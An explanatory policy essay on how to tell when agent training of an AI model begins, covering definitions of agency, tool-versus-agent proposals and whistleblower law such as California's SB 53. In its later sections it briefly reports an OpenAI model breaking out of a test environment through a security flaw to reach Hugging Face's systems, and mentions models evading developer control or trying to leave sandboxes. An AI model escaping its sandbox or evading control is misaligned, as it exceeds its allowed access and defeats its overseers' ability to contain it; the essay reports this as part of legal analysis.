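Whether agent training has begun is a question about how developers are changing the model. Except in borderline cases, someone with access to the tasks, settings and reward can answer it on the day the run starts. Whether the model will act as an autonomous agent is a prediction about how people will use it, and depends on things that may not exist yet, such as the harness and permissions. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model from the deployer, who connects it to tools, and the user, who gives it a goal. These may be separate parties, so the people who ran the training may not know what the model will be able to do.

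Whether a model acts as an agent is a separate question from whether it was trained to be one. PaLM acted as an agent in the ReAct experiments although nobody had changed its parameters for that purpose. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model that has only learned to continue human text has no goals of its own, but if the prompt describes a goal, the most likely continuation is what a person with that goal would have written. They worry that the "Scientist AI" they propose as a safe alternative to agents, which only estimates how probable an answer is, could also be turned into an agent. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do next and have another program carry out the replies.

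The reverse also happens. A model may go through thousands of episodes in a sandbox and then be used only to answer questions in a chat window with no tools. The training may also fail to carry over. LinkedIn's build-repair model went through agent training, but that did little to produce a better agent for the full pipeline.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one model can have very different profiles as an agent, depending on its tools and surroundings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something people can adjust to suit a particular use. On these accounts, being an agent is a property of a whole system at a particular time. Butlin disagrees, and would not call PaLM an agent however good the prompt. He thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as more of its behaviour comes from what it has learned, and remains one after training stops. If so, agent training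 can begin with the first update of a run, when the system is not yet an agent.

Confusing how a model was trained with what it does leads to bad inferences. Knowing that a model was only fine-tuned on examples isn't enough to conclude that it will be harmless with a terminal, nor does a model's working all night show that it was trained with multi-turn RL.

### Agency by degrees

The answer can depend on which definition of an agent the engineer used, and definitions vary widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. One from Masterman and colleagues in 2024 requires a language model that plans and acts over several iterations. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly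 works. Nine of them mention coordination with other agents, and requiring that would exclude a model that fixes a bug on its own.

Many researchers have stopped looking for a yes or no and describe agency as a matter of degree. Four of these accounts differ in what they measure:

| Account | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning |
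| Shavit and colleagues | complexity of goals, complexity of environments, adaptability, independent execution |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |
| Bengio and colleagues | affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence |

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types every query, picks the papers and writes up the results, whereas a system like WebGPT can do some of that from a single question. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts Chan and colleagues' four characteristics as the source of the new risks from agents. Bengio and colleagues describe affordances as the actions open to a system.

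The accounts conflict on what counts as agency and how its parts combine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, while Shavit and colleagues explicitly keep it separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give a higher score for acting on physical objects, but Shavit and colleagues think many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots. For Chan and colleagues, each characteristic adds to agency, especially together with the others. Bengio and colleagues require all three of their characteristics, so a very intelligent system with no goals is not an agent. That is why they think their Scientist AI could be both powerful and safe.

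Chan and colleagues come closest to describing training, because two of the characteristics they list refer to what developers designed or trained a system to do. But they stress that RL is not the only way to make an agent, and all four accounts are ways to rate systems rather than training runs.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account is the easiest to apply because it defines levels from 0 to 5 for each dimension. One dimension, efficacy, combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, mediated by people or physical. The table applies their levels to three systems and adds their own scores for ChatGPT-3.5.

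| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Copilot did one automated task under a programmer's direct oversight, which matches the paper's description of level 1 autonomy. WebGPT carried out a whole search by itself but pursued a single goal. In this it resembled the Go program AlphaGo, which the paper rates 3 for autonomy and 2 for goal complexity. WebGPT could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Codex, as Lopopolo described it, worked alone in a repository full of special tooling, which fits level 4, independence in certain circumstances. It also had to handle many subgoals, from reproducing a bug to answering reviewers. It gets a 2 for generality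 because all its tasks belonged to software development.

Codex's score for efficacy is the least certain. It merged its own code and so changed real software with no person in between, which means its environment was not simulated, mediated or physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could act directly through other programs. They gave the model a 3 and described its environment as primarily mediated.

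ChatGPT's scores are the odd ones, because it ranks above WebGPT in both goal complexity and generality even though its trainers scored one reply at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the levels, but if they did, ChatGPT would lead ten to nine. An engineer who used this scale to date the start of agent training would rank ChatGPT, which had no such training, above WebGPT, a browsing agent trained by imitation and multi-turn RL.

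## What does the answer mean for rules and for employees who report?

California's law on frontier AI, the EU's channel for reports about AI companies, and the main whistleblower bill before the US Congress all depend on danger or on breaches of law, so none of them requires anyone to know when agent training began. The date would matter under a rule that allowed AI tools but restricted agents. Developers would then need to know which training runs were illegal, and employees which runs they could safely report.

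### Proposals that allow tools

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. In the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with both a plan to kill everyone and a plan to cure all diseases. If the AI were a tool, a person could reject the plan to kill everyone.

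A training team would have trouble applying this distinction because it depends on the harness. The same model is a tool if the harness displays each command and waits for approval, and an agent if the harness runs the commands immediately. Calculating is also hard to separate from executing in the shopping-cart repair, because the model can't work out the right patch until somebody or something has opened `invoice.py`. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two.

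The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would only estimate probabilities, so a team could check a training run by looking at what it rewards. A run would pass if it rewarded accurate probabilities but not if it rewarded finished tasks, so WebGPT's RL stage would clearly fail. But a user could still make an agent later using a model that passed the check.

Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human (2025) argues that systems combining high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". AI tools would remain available. A chess program would presumably be acceptable, since it is not general. But all three properties come in degrees, and autonomy also depends on permissions that someone may grant long after training. Generality is also hard to judge. OpenAI's Codex does only software work, but the model inside it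 may be as general as any chatbot.

### Would tools stay tools?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to advising people would lose out to agents, because agents are more useful and also learn better. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each of a coding agent's 100 commands, the agent would spend 50 minutes waiting. Supervision can also stop being useful. When people and chess programs played as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

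Branwen also argues that being able to act can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, what to look up and how long to compute. It can also just answer, as a tool does, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. In the shopping-cart example, the model did better when it could open a second file before writing its patch. *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, adds that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that AI companies want agents because their customers do.

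One reply is that there are many levels of autonomy between giving advice and acting without limits. Trading programs already buy and sell on their own within tight constraints, and a program that picks its own training examples isn't dangerous for that reason alone. Another reply is that most of an agent's intellectual ability comes from a large model trained on fixed data, and the agent adds fairly little to it.

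The coding experiments give evidence for both sides. GPT-4 Turbo fixed far more bugs when it worked in a loop than when it gave a single answer, as Branwen would expect, but Agentless, which follows a set workflow, soon beat every open-source agent. Much of Kimi-Dev's skill as an agent also came from training on single steps. By 2026, though, strong models did best when they chose their own next steps, so Branwen's prediction has held up well for programming. Branwen accepts that regulation might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and argues only that the pressure to adopt them will remain. A rule that permits tools would therefore also have to cover what customers do with a model after its training.

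### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

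The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects employees who report more than illegal conduct. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An agent could plausibly do the last two, but the bill never calls an AI system an "agent".

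This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds it unclear which employees that includes. It could be everyone who works on information security, or just the safety team. An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a breach of law, and that now includes a breach of SB 53.

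In Europe, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use a European Commission tool to report "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act anonymously (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool launched in late November 2025, and contractors and shareholders are among those who can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). At first, people who used it had no legal protection against retaliation. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect them starting on 2 August 2026 (quoted in Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*).

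Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but as of 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing, Congress had passed neither. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report any of three things:

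- a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a lapse in security that could let somebody steal advanced AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions "intelligent software agent" only as an example in its definition of AI, so a report about a chatbot would count just as much.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to drop the words about failing to respond. As drafted, an employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite any response in its defence. A separate House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would make leading state protections national, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Future of Privacy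 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also includes a three-year clause restricting the states.

### One engineer and one setting

Suppose California bans agent training at frontier developers without defining the term. An engineer at one of these companies notices that somebody has changed a training run's settings from `max_turns=1` to `max_turns=50` and given the model a tool for running commands.

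The setting alone doesn't prove a breach, since the job might be a test of a finished model, and 50 is a maximum that the model may never approach. The engineer would have good grounds for a report if they found that the job updates the model's parameters and that, in the logged sessions, the model runs commands, responds to the results and ends the attempt itself before it gets a reward. This would be agent training on any of the reasonable definitions.

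Section 1102.5 protects the engineer if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The engineer can report to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. If the company fires the engineer and the case goes to court, the engineer must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. LawAI considers the state's penalty of up to $10,000 far too small to deter a large developer, though the engineer could also sue for damages.

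Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

- **The limit rises from 50 to 100.** The run was agent training already, so the breach is the run itself. An engineer who reported only the change would be reporting the wrong thing.
- **The limit rises from 1 to 3, for programming puzzles.** RLEF's training was like this, and it is a borderline case. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether it is banned, and neither could be confident that a court would find the belief reasonable.
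- **The engineer is a contractor.** Section 1102.5 covers only employees, although LawAI thinks a long-term, full-time contractor might persuade a court to count them as one. The federal bill would cover contractors, but as Gitau and colleagues point out, it protects reports of breaches of federal law and not of state law.
- **There is no ban.** This is the present situation, and raising a turn limit is legal.

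Even without a ban, the engineer might find that the company has broken its own promises. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promised a risk assessment before any long-running agent training, skipping it would be a breach that any employee could report.

Otherwise the engineer has to show danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment through an unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Under SB 53, that employee would have needed a job the law covers and a reasonable belief that the harm could reach the catastrophic threshold. A turn limit of 50 wouldn't establish that, but logs of a model repeatedly trying to leave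 its sandbox might help.

### Which rule could an engineer apply?

SB 53 contains some useful tests for a definition, though they were written for other terms, such as "frontier model". By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update those terms. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The table applies these tests to possible rules on agents, using invented limits.

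| What the rule forbids | How a developer could evade it | Harmless work it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the intention of making an agent | describe the run as research on reasoning | a student's agent for a text game |
| Training a model to a time horizon above eight hours | test the model in a poor harness | a capable model that only answers questions |
| More than ten turns per episode | have the model put many commands in one script | a tutoring model practising long conversations |
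| More than 10,000 sandbox hours per run | replace real software with simulated tools | grading millions of single answers |
| More than an hour of unattended work | pay somebody to click "continue" every hour | translating documents overnight, one at a time |

An honest developer can easily apply a rule about intentions in advance, but outsiders would need internal messages or testimony to enforce it. Intentions may also be unclear inside the company, as the work of OpenAI's "Agents" team on o1 suggests.

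Outsiders can test capabilities, but only once the model exists, and not very precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show whether the model would have broken an eight-hour limit. One advantage of a capability rule over the others is that it covers models that became good agents through imitation or better pretraining.

Developers set turn limits before a run starts, and an auditor can compare the settings with the logs. But it is easy to fit the same work into fewer turns. A model that needs 100 commands can write ten scripts of ten commands each, although it then can't respond to each command's result unless it writes that response into the script. A company could also avoid multi-turn RL and train by imitation, as Kimi-Dev's developers did.

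Total sandbox hours are a poor way to distinguish checking single answers from running agent sessions. Checking five million single answers at ten seconds each takes about 13,900 hours, and running 100,000 agent sessions of ten minutes each takes about 16,700. A limit on how long each sandbox stays open would separate these two cases easily, but it would also apply to a single patch with a slow test suite. A developer could also get around it by saving the files and continuing in a new sandbox.

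Limiting how long an agent may run unattended makes more sense for use than for training, since nobody watches 512 containers during an RL run anyway. Even in use, the person who clicks "continue" may not be supervising much. Branwen cites signs that operational pressure was turning American drone pilots into rubber stamps.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes RL, so a developer can't avoid the law by shifting computation from pretraining to RL. This threshold is simpler than any rule in the table, but it covers a huge model that only predicts text and misses a small one trained as an agent.

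A limit on turns looks like the best of these for a rule about agents, if it also counts the commands inside scripts and the turns in any recorded sessions that the model imitates. It would still catch some harmless work, which is a reason to make the consequence mild. The rule could require developers who exceed the limit to notify a regulator and assess the risks, but not to stop. The engineer who saw the number of allowed turns go from 1 to 50 could then report that the company had filed no notice, without having to decide what an agent is.
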